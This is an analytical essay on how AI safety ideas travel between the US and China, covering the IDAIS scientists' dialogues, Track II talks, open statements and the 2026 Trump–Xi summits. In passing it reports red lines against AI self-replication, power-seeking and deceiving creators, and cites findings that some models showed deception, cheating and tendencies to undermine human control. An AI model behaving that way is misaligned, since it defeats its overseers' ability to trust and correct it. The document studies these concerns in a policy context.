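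Other evidence would nearly prove a claim of influence. Suppose an archive held a draft of the speech without the passage on mutual security, a note from an adviser recommending that Gorbachev take the idea from the Palme report, and a later draft with the passage in it. That sequence would be hard to explain unless the report had influenced the speech. Looking for such evidence is called a smoking-gun test. Failing it barely weakens the claim, because most real influence leaves no such note, or leaves it in a file that stays unopened for decades.

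A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. If an investigator starts with a 50% probability that foreign influence mattered, Bayes's rule gives the updated probability after the search.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if influence was real | Chance of finding it if it was not | Probability of influence if found | Probability of influence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser knew the report in time (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
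| Drafts and a note show the change (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The 61% figure is 95 divided by the sum of 95 and 60. Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case only if they are independent. Arbatov's memoirs and Gorbachev's praise of the Social Democrats are not fully independent, because both men belonged to the same circle and had an interest in telling the same story.

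For AI, a hoop test might be whether the officials who drafted a rule had met the foreign idea before they wrote it. Failing a hoop test counts heavily against a claim of foreign influence, whether the claim is about the EU, the United States or China. A smoking gun might be two drafts, one dated before a foreign proposal and one after, with a note that gives the proposal as the reason for the change. The EU and the United States publish many of their drafts, while China publishes far fewer, so a missing smoking gun counts for less against a claim about China than against the same claim about the EU.

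## How do scientists and campaigners carry AI warnings across borders?

Cold War physicists met abroad, agreed on a text or a plan, and then relied on those among them who could get a hearing at home. Scientists who worry about AI have copied this method, and they also write assessments at the request of governments and sign public statements. Former officials and military officers hold private talks about AI in weapons. These channels have different funders and audiences, which affects how far a warning can spread.

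### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the nearest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first one. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum runs the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from companies that develop AI. The participants discuss technical risks and possible rules, usually for a day or more, and write a short statement in English and Chinese. At three of the first four meetings, they presented the statement to officials or politicians in person.

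The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The scientists called for coordinated action on safety research and governance, which few governments would have opposed. In Beijing in March 2024 they were much more specific, proposing "red lines" that AI systems should never cross. In the text that IDAIS published, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, act to increase its own power unduly, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK reported two more red lines, which would bar systems from autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious losses and from deceiving their creators about whether they might cross the other lines.

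On the second day in Beijing, the scientists took the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, records that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Organisers have an interest in reporting enthusiasm, but a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* also described the officials' presence as a signal of tacit endorsement.

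The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt mostly with who would enforce the list of forbidden behaviour. In the statement from IDAIS (2024), the scientists asked states to treat AI safety as a "global public good". They wanted agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, a framework requiring developers to give assurances of safety, and research into ways of checking what developers and governments claim. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, and that states could make market access conditional on meeting global standards. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was among those who joined the scientists in Venice to discuss how to carry out the proposals.

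The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on AI systems that deceive people. The scientists asked governments to require safety tests from developers before and after release, and to agree on red lines that an international body could help verify. They also wanted more work on systems designed to be safe from the start. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes that the earlier statements had described the dangers as largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems could already undermine their creators' control and had shown a tendency to do so. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

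The signatories changed along with the demands. IDAIS's published signatory lists grew from about 20 names in 2023 to 32 in 2025. Only seven people signed all four statements, and two of those run organisations behind the meetings. The newer signatories include several people with official or semi-official jobs. Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European standards committee for AI, signed in Venice. The Shanghai signatories included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that advises on policy and helps to set technical standards. People like these can take a statement directly to those writing rules, which is probably more useful than a short meeting with a minister.

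The dialogues have reached powerful people. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, one of the signatories, met a vice minister of science and technology. He also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior figures. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss of human control, the subject of most of his public speeches that week, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

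There is less evidence that people have used the statements. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing text in an article recommending red lines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers signed statements in Venice and Shanghai, published a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 that sets red lines for self-replication, strategic deception and cyberattacks, among other things. These red lines overlap considerably with the Beijing list, but the framework also resembles safety policies at Western AI companies, so the Beijing list was not the only possible model. The framework offers guidance to developers and does not bind them. The section on Beijing covers whether such ideas have gone further into Chinese policy.

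### Assessments that governments ask for

IDAIS participants enter politics uninvited, whereas the governments that attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists an advisory panel with one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. More than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's chairmanship, with full discretion over the content. The report also lists a secretariat drawn from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Montreal, so the British government supplied part of the labour.

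Under this arrangement, diplomats cannot strike out a sentence that embarrasses them, but a government that nominates a panel member has not agreed to anything in the report. The report can still give officials in different countries the same account of a problem, as Haas expected expert communities to do. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the year before the 2026 edition. Some leading models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes the ability to recognise that they are taking a test.

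The United States backed the first edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, which Britain, China and the European Union supported. People in Washington could still read the same evidence, but the refusal deprived American supporters of regulation of a useful argument, that their own government had already endorsed this account of the risks.

The United Nations has since created a second assessment body, which depends more directly on the consent of governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. China had pressed for an early start. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

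The panel reports to a new annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired when it first met in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records an opening plenary about science and shared understanding, but the governments present cared more about "capacity-building", meaning help for countries that lack the means to develop and use AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultation. Most groups ranked safety first, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

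Most of the audience for a panel that warns of extreme risks therefore came for another reason. The panel can still be useful, since poorer countries also need to know what AI systems can do, but it is unlikely to change policy quickly. It is easy to identify what each of the two assessments produced, but neither body's own publications can show that its work affected policy.

### Open statements

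Organisers of an open statement don't need any government's permission. They write a few sentences, collect well-known names, and release the text when journalists are likely to notice. In September 2025 a group of non-profits, including The Future Society, launched a call for AI red lines as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, quoted in The Verge Today, said that voluntary pledges were not enough and that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth". Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

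A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released the Statement on Superintelligence. The term means AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories asked for a ban on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported that more than 850 public figures had signed at launch.

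*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came from inside the AI industry. It concerns automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of this development, in case the world comes to need them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the day of publication with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, Nolan (2026) had reported more than 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

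The named signatories are unusually senior. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, said the support came from all the major Western AI laboratories.

| | Red lines call (September 2025) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) |
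|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Governments at the UN | Governments and the public | The US government |
| Names at launch | More than 200 | More than 850 | 1,134 |
| American signatures | Stuart Russell | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice | Dario Amodei |
| European signatures | Mary Robinson | Mary Robinson | Staff of Inherent Laboratories, London |
| Chinese signatures | Zeng Yi | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | No Chinese laboratory among those Clark names |

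All three Chinese scientists in the table had already signed IDAIS statements, as had Robinson. The dialogues seem to have created a pool of people whom organisers can ask to sign, so a long list of statements may have fewer different Chinese signatories than it appears to. The American signatories are more varied politically. Bannon is a former adviser to President Trump and Rice was President Obama's national security adviser, and they agree so rarely that their agreement here is informative.

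The pacing statement is harder to read as outside pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the day after publication that the company had helped shape the wording. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he had also discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. If those conversations took place before the statement appeared, it did not cause them. The signatories argue that no company can risk slowing down alone. This is plausible, but it also lets each of them support restraint without practising any. They want an option that only an international agreement could give them. In this they resemble Putnam's export-district legislators, who would accept a package but not half of it. An agreement would have to include China, but the statement is addressed to the US government.

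Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal papal letter), *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Without needing a conference or a list of signatures, bishops, priests and Catholic schools can pass its arguments on to people who will never read a statement by computer scientists. Any effect would show up first in how ordinary Catholics think about AI, and only much later, if at all, in law.

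### The agreement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The American Presidency Project. This was the first time the two countries had made this statement, and it is the best candidate for a success of Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts), because American and Chinese experts had privately agreed on the same principle some months earlier.

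Scientists and campaigners have carried AI warnings across borders through a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019. The idea came out of a conference in Beijing that July, where Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who later signed three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The dialogue has received funding from the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest founded, and from the Berggruen Institute, which also helped host IDAIS in Venice. By January 2025 the teams had met eleven times. They published nothing for the first few years so that participants could speak freely.

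The participants described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025). Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought these were the most useful documents. A country that believes the other does not understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety and rush its own weapons into service, and the memos weakened that reason. The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so that the players would discuss the danger without defending their own side. The first set of scenarios already included AI and the use of nuclear weapons.

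In the spring of 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams shared an understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had run Pentagon policy earlier in the Biden administration, so he knew the people who would have to approve an official statement of this principle. He told the January 2025 audience that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not claim that the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Forrest went further and traced the progress to a glossary of AI terms that the teams had compiled. The dates count against this, because the teams published the glossary in August 2024, after they had announced their shared understanding and well after the two governments had begun to negotiate.

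DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes another series of unofficial talks, whose American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's centre for AI. The American members met Pentagon officials before the May 2024 session in Thailand and planned to do so again afterwards. A former senior official in the group said that participants could simply talk to old colleagues "over a beer". The same person believed that without Track II talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is the most direct claim of influence anyone has made, but it comes from an anonymous participant with an interest in the talks being seen as influential, and it concerns the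 2023 agenda, not the 2024 nuclear statement.

The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, so American officials did not need an unofficial dialogue to give them the idea. In June 2023, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed a worldwide agreement that AI should never authorise a nuclear strike without a human, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Days before the San Francisco meeting, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that the two presidents were about to pledge to keep AI from controlling nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). After the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested human control of nuclear weapons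 as the next topic. Because so many people recommended the same principle, similar wording cannot show who borrowed it from whom.

China changed its position, but there is almost no record of why. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, its government declined to endorse a document on military AI that contained a similar principle. Two months later, Xi accepted the principle. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked how that had happened. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making, and added only that the two countries had not had this agreement when the presidents met a year earlier and now did.

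Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate. He says the Chinese were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk and reluctant to separate themselves from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. On PBS he said that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the AI talks for the two presidents. He calls Track II discussions "valuable" but does not credit them with any part in the nuclear statement, and he insists that they cannot replace talks between governments. As a negotiator, he may be understating the help he had. The closest Chinese acknowledgement is in the state newspaper China Daily, which wrote that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had helped to identify areas of agreement on AI in national security, but did not credit it with Xi's decision.

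The evidence is consistent with the claim, since well-connected people on both sides had agreed on the principle early enough to influence the statement. But no published document or first-hand account shows that they did. The American government would very likely have sought the statement anyway. Track II may have made it easier for Beijing to accept, because Chinese experts had already examined the idea for traps and could tell officials that they had found none. If so, the influence ran through Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua.

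Even if Track II deserves part of the credit for the declaration, the declaration itself was limited. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was not a formal agreement. It has no means of checking compliance, and it leaves open how much of the information and advice that reaches a president may come from AI. Sullivan said on the day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing over control, so the two governments had publicly promised to avoid something that neither was about to do.

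### Who speaks, and with whose permission?

Critics have good reasons to doubt that these channels have much influence. Participants volunteer or are chosen by the organisers, and people who think the risks of AI absurd seldom travel to meetings like the one in Venice. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" about safety there. We should expect agreement among people who accepted the invitation, so it is weak evidence of scientific opinion in either country.

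This objection is strongest against statements presented as the scientific view. It matters less for dialogues meant to find out what the other side thinks, which can be useful even if neither side persuades the other. In the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, the Americans learned that their Chinese counterparts were more doubtful about when, or whether, AI would match human intelligence in all areas. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that many Chinese researchers and companies were concentrating on practical applications instead.

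A more serious worry is that Chinese participants may be speaking with official permission. Some work for state bodies, and a former vice foreign minister would be very unlikely to sign a statement on red lines that her government strongly opposed. A Chinese signature may therefore show only what Beijing already tolerates, and foreigners who mistake it for an independent opinion will overestimate how many people they have persuaded.

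But a participant with official connections is also a good messenger. The former American official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their arguments to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report was the fastest way. The events of 2024 also suggest that the experts had some freedom to depart from their government's position. The Tsinghua team accepted human control of nuclear decisions in the spring, while the government was still refusing similar language in September. Perhaps the experts accepted the idea before their government did. Or Beijing may have already decided to concede the point and was saving it for a meeting with Biden, in which case the experts were testing the American reaction. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation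 is right.

The American participants are not independent of their government either. Many are former officials, and some hope to return. David Edelman, a former White House official on the Brookings team, defends the arrangement in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says that Track II (unofficial) talks produce ideas, not policies, and that governments can take up what they like and deny any connection with the rest. Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on a single problem. His colleague Ryan Hass contrasts Track II talks with the official talks of May 2024, which he calls "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. But deniability makes influence harder to measure, because an idea leaves less evidence when a government can deny where it came from.

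Joint texts may also be too general to bind anyone. Sullivan concedes that the nuclear statement looks like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person would argue for the opposite, but he replies that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy to get. That is a fair defence of the effort, though it does not make the statement more precise. Some unofficial work is more precise. Shanahan's group moved from discussing principles to discussing specific accidents, such as an autonomous weapon killing a pilot by mistake, and found that neither country would believe the other's explanation. The members then began to draft standards for testing military AI and investigating such incidents. Others could tell whether a government was following standards like these, but neither government has adopted them.

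A similar idea has recently appeared in official talks. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Tsinghua centre and several Western institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, Tsinghua experts' proposals included a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, according to Concordia AI. Xiao (2026), a founding member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the governments had by then gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two sides had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

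The experts made their proposal first, and the official one is close to it. But Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so diplomats looking for a modest first step with a rival could well have thought of the idea without the experts.

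## Can trade and technology deals win domestic support for AI safety measures?

The official proposal for an AI incident channel between China and the United States came out of trade talks. Governments can use trade to offer something to people who do not care about AI safety or mildly dislike it. This is the idea behind synergistic linkage, which the leaders at Bonn tried by linking German growth and American oil prices.

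### Fifteen votes

Suppose a legislature of 100 members is considering an agreement with a foreign government, under which both countries would test their most capable AI models before release. Forty members support it and 60 oppose it. Fifteen of the opponents represent farming districts. They think the tests are a nuisance but would accept them in return for export sales that only the foreign government can allow. If the agreement includes those sales, it passes by 55 to 45, even though the fifteen have not changed their opinion of the tests.

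If the foreign government instead cuts tariffs on medical equipment from districts whose members already supported the agreement, it gains no votes.

The foreign government may also want something in return. Suppose it asks for advanced AI chips, and eight of the 40 original supporters are security hawks. They favour testing because they fear what powerful AI could do, but they fear a rival with a great deal of computing power more. If the package includes the chips, these eight withdraw their support and it fails, since losing just five supporters would produce a tie.

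| What the members vote on | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety agreement alone | 40 | 60 | Fails |
| The agreement with export sales for the fifteen | 55 | 45 | Passes |
| The agreement with a concession to firm supporters only | 40 | 60 | Fails |
| The agreement with export sales and chips, if eight hawks leave | 47 | 53 | Fails |
| The agreement, when the export sales will happen anyway | 40 | 60 | Fails |

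In the last row, the foreign government has already promised to buy the crops whatever happens to the agreement, so the fifteen have what they wanted and no reason to give anything in return. Linkage therefore needs a trade gain that depends on the safety measure and a group that would otherwise have blocked the measure. A summit that covers both soybeans and AI may not meet either condition.

### Three summits in one year

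Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, with AI and trade on the agenda each time. Their countries were in a trade-war truce that the two leaders had agreed to in South Korea in October 2025, after tariffs briefly reached triple digits. Commersant, a Georgian business outlet, reported that China had also delayed new export controls on rare earths, which many high-tech products require, and promised to buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

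| Summit | AI | Trade | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue to begin | Farm purchases of $17 billion a year, Boeing jets, talks on rare-earth shortages | Outside the new Board of Trade, which handles non-sensitive goods |
| Washington, September | Next round of the dialogue set for November; a channel for incidents | Proposed tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods | Technology disputes unresolved |
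| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails"; by the American account, humans to take part in military decisions | Tariff cuts and the future of the truce left for December | Tighter American controls three days earlier |

The Beijing summit produced the most for American exporters. Dang reported in the South China Morning Post that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, in addition to the soybeans. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* also lists Boeing jets, renewed access for American beef and poultry, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. China promised to address American concerns about rare earth shortages and its restrictions on processing equipment. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg was unimpressed because neither government had explained which goods were non-sensitive or when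 the boards would start work.

The two leaders also agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-year analysis, notes that China had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States had issued no matching statement.

The dialogue began before the September summit, at a round of trade talks in New York. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng was in charge for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The same round covered tariff cuts, the new boards and an extension of the truce.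 China's delay of its rare earth export controls was part of the truce, so it also depended on the extension.

After Xi's visit to Washington, Arcand (2026), in *Trade Details Revealed After Xi's Visit to America*, reported that lower tariffs would apply to $60 billion worth of imports, which seems to combine about $30 billion on each side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the Board of Trade had started work that week and that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

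Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was friendly but produced little on trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a brief hug and unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. American officials had said beforehand that there would be no Board of Trade agreement to announce. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the tariff cuts and the future of the truce seemed likely to wait for a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. By then the truce had a new expiry date in January.

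### One agreement, two texts

After the Washington summit, each government published its own version of the AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". In both versions, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents, which the White House calls SI incidents and the State Council calls AI incidents.

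"Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for artificial intelligence in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that both sides had agreed to use the term. If so, the Chinese government did not start using it in its own account of the Shenzhen meeting. In that account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump talks about super intelligence and Xi still talks about AI.

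The two governments almost certainly mean the same technology, but the difference in wording could matter when somebody has to use the channel. If someone read "super intelligence" as researchers do, to mean AI far beyond human ability, a channel for SI incidents could not be used until such a system existed, while a channel for AI incidents could be used now to report a model that had broken into a hospital's network. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

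The unclear meaning of "incident" is a bigger gap. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either government would have to disclose. The American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That narrows the term a little, though each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

The leaders also described the purpose differently. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Chinese readout in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that people must keep control of it. According to the readout, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's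 guardrail. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments". Trump's warmer words come only from the Chinese side, which wanted the dialogue to look important. His post, written for an American audience, is probably the better guide to what he was prepared to change at home.

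### What Shenzhen added

In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance, a news aggregator. The details come mostly from Bessent, who later told the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would go well beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

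However, Bessent gave more than one version of the commitment. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. An armed drone that picks out and destroys a single truck without human approval would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not a rule about major operations. This difference affects most of the autonomous weapons that armies are likely to build in the next few years.

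The Chinese account of the meeting contains no version of the military commitment. According to Xiong, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI that always remains under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. By contrast, both governments negotiated and published the Lima statement of 2024. Until China confirms the new understanding, it is better treated as an American official's report of a conversation.

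At the same summit Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control. A government can reject global rules and still accept a few bilateral guardrails. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had drawn this distinction in September, writing in a post that the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The distinction makes the American position consistent but limits what the dialogue can produce. For example, an inspectorate with powers over both countries' laboratories seems to be ruled out.

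It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share model-testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as due. The presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the governments may count that as the November exchange, but there seems to be no public report of a separate session between officials. By early December, neither government had published a testing procedure, a definition of an incident or the name of an office that would answer an alert.

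### Was this linkage?

Some evidence suggests that trade and AI talks were linked. The same two men, Bessent and He, negotiated tariffs and AI in the same round of talks, so they could have traded one for the other. In Shenzhen, Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence together as areas for cooperation. Asia Society describes the AI dialogue as coming out of Bessent's trade negotiations.

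The order of events doesn't fit this explanation well, though. China made its largest farm commitment in May, four months before the two governments agreed on an incident channel, and the published terms, which run through 2028, include no condition about AI. This matches the last row of the table, where farmers get their sales whatever happens to the safety agreement. If the administration had needed those sales to win support for the AI dialogue, it would have had strong reason to present the two together. Instead, it publicised the farm sales and issued no matching statement about the dialogue.

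In November the leaders had even less to trade. Whatever understanding they reached on military AI, they reached it without settling the tariff cuts or the future of the truce. They may have privately made one depend on the other, with the trade terms to follow in Miami, but neither government has published anything that suggests this. Bessent, who was better placed to know than any other American, said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

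If there was a bargain, chips would have been the natural concession, since American export controls keep the best ones out of China. But on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Xi still called for coordination on AI risks three days after the new restrictions, which suggests he was not offering AI cooperation in exchange for chips.

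Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. He had an interest in making the controls look painless. But if he is right, a package that included H200s would lose the security hawks' votes in exchange for something China does not much want.

The most important missing evidence is a domestic group that dropped its opposition to AI safety measures because of a trade or technology deal. In the United States, this might be a farm-state senator who had opposed AI talks with China but accepted them because they came with soybean sales. In China, it might be a ministry that refused to share information about AI accidents until its exporters were promised lower tariffs. No such group appears in the public accounts of the three summits. This absence is not very informative about China, where a dispute between ministries would probably stay private, but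 it is stronger evidence about the United States, where senators usually speak publicly about soybean exports.

Nobody had to change sides because hardly anybody was trying to block the AI terms. A dialogue and a telephone line required little of either government, and no legislature voted on the terms because they were not a treaty. The American side pressed for the incident channel and the Chinese side was happy to announce it, so neither needed a concession in return. The evidence therefore favours the view that AI and trade were simply on the same agenda. Trade brought the leaders together, and they discussed AI while they were there.

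This could change if the dialogue turns to measures that would hurt companies. Mandatory testing before release would delay products, and a limit on the pace of development would cost the leading companies a great deal of money. Such measures would face serious opposition, and their supporters would have to find the fifteen votes.

Trade may not be the right thing to offer such opponents. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September while warning that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead. Soybean sales would do little for an executive with that worry, but the kind of joint restraint that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to make possible might win him over. Each country would then agree to limit its own AI companies. This would directly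 benefit people who can obstruct a safety measure, whereas the benefits of farm sales reach them only through several steps of congressional bargaining.

### What trade talks do for a safety channel, and to it

Discussing AI alongside trade has some value in itself. Trade brought back official talks on AI after a long gap following the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Trade negotiators meet often, because truces expire and tariffs need adjusting, and Bessent has both a long-standing interest in AI and the president's authority to negotiate. Soviet experts lacked this kind of access under Brezhnev. In September Trump was publicly calling fears about AI a hoax, and it is hard to imagine him travelling to a summit solely about AI safety.

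Trade also gives some people a reason to want good relations between countries. A soybean farmer in Illinois may have no opinion about AI incidents, but he wants the Chinese government to keep buying, and he will dislike any quarrel that endangers the whole relationship. This indirectly protects the two countries' talks on AI, as long as they remain a minor part of a relationship he values, but it does not lead him to support any particular safety measure.

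An AI dialogue held within trade talks could end if those talks collapse. There is a precedent in other fields. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended talks with the United States on climate change and cooperation on narcotics and the return of illegal immigrants, none of which concerned Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the recent results on narcotics and repatriation, asked for coordination on AI, and then warned that the United States should avoid major setbacks over Taiwan.

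Attaching an AI channel to existing trade talks could make it easier to set up but less likely to last. As a rough illustration, suppose two governments have a 30% chance of setting up a separate AI channel and an 80% chance of setting up one attached to the talks. Once set up, the separate channel has a 90% chance of surviving each year. The attached channel faces the same hazards and also depends on the trade truce, which has an 80% chance of holding each year, so its chance of surviving a year is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

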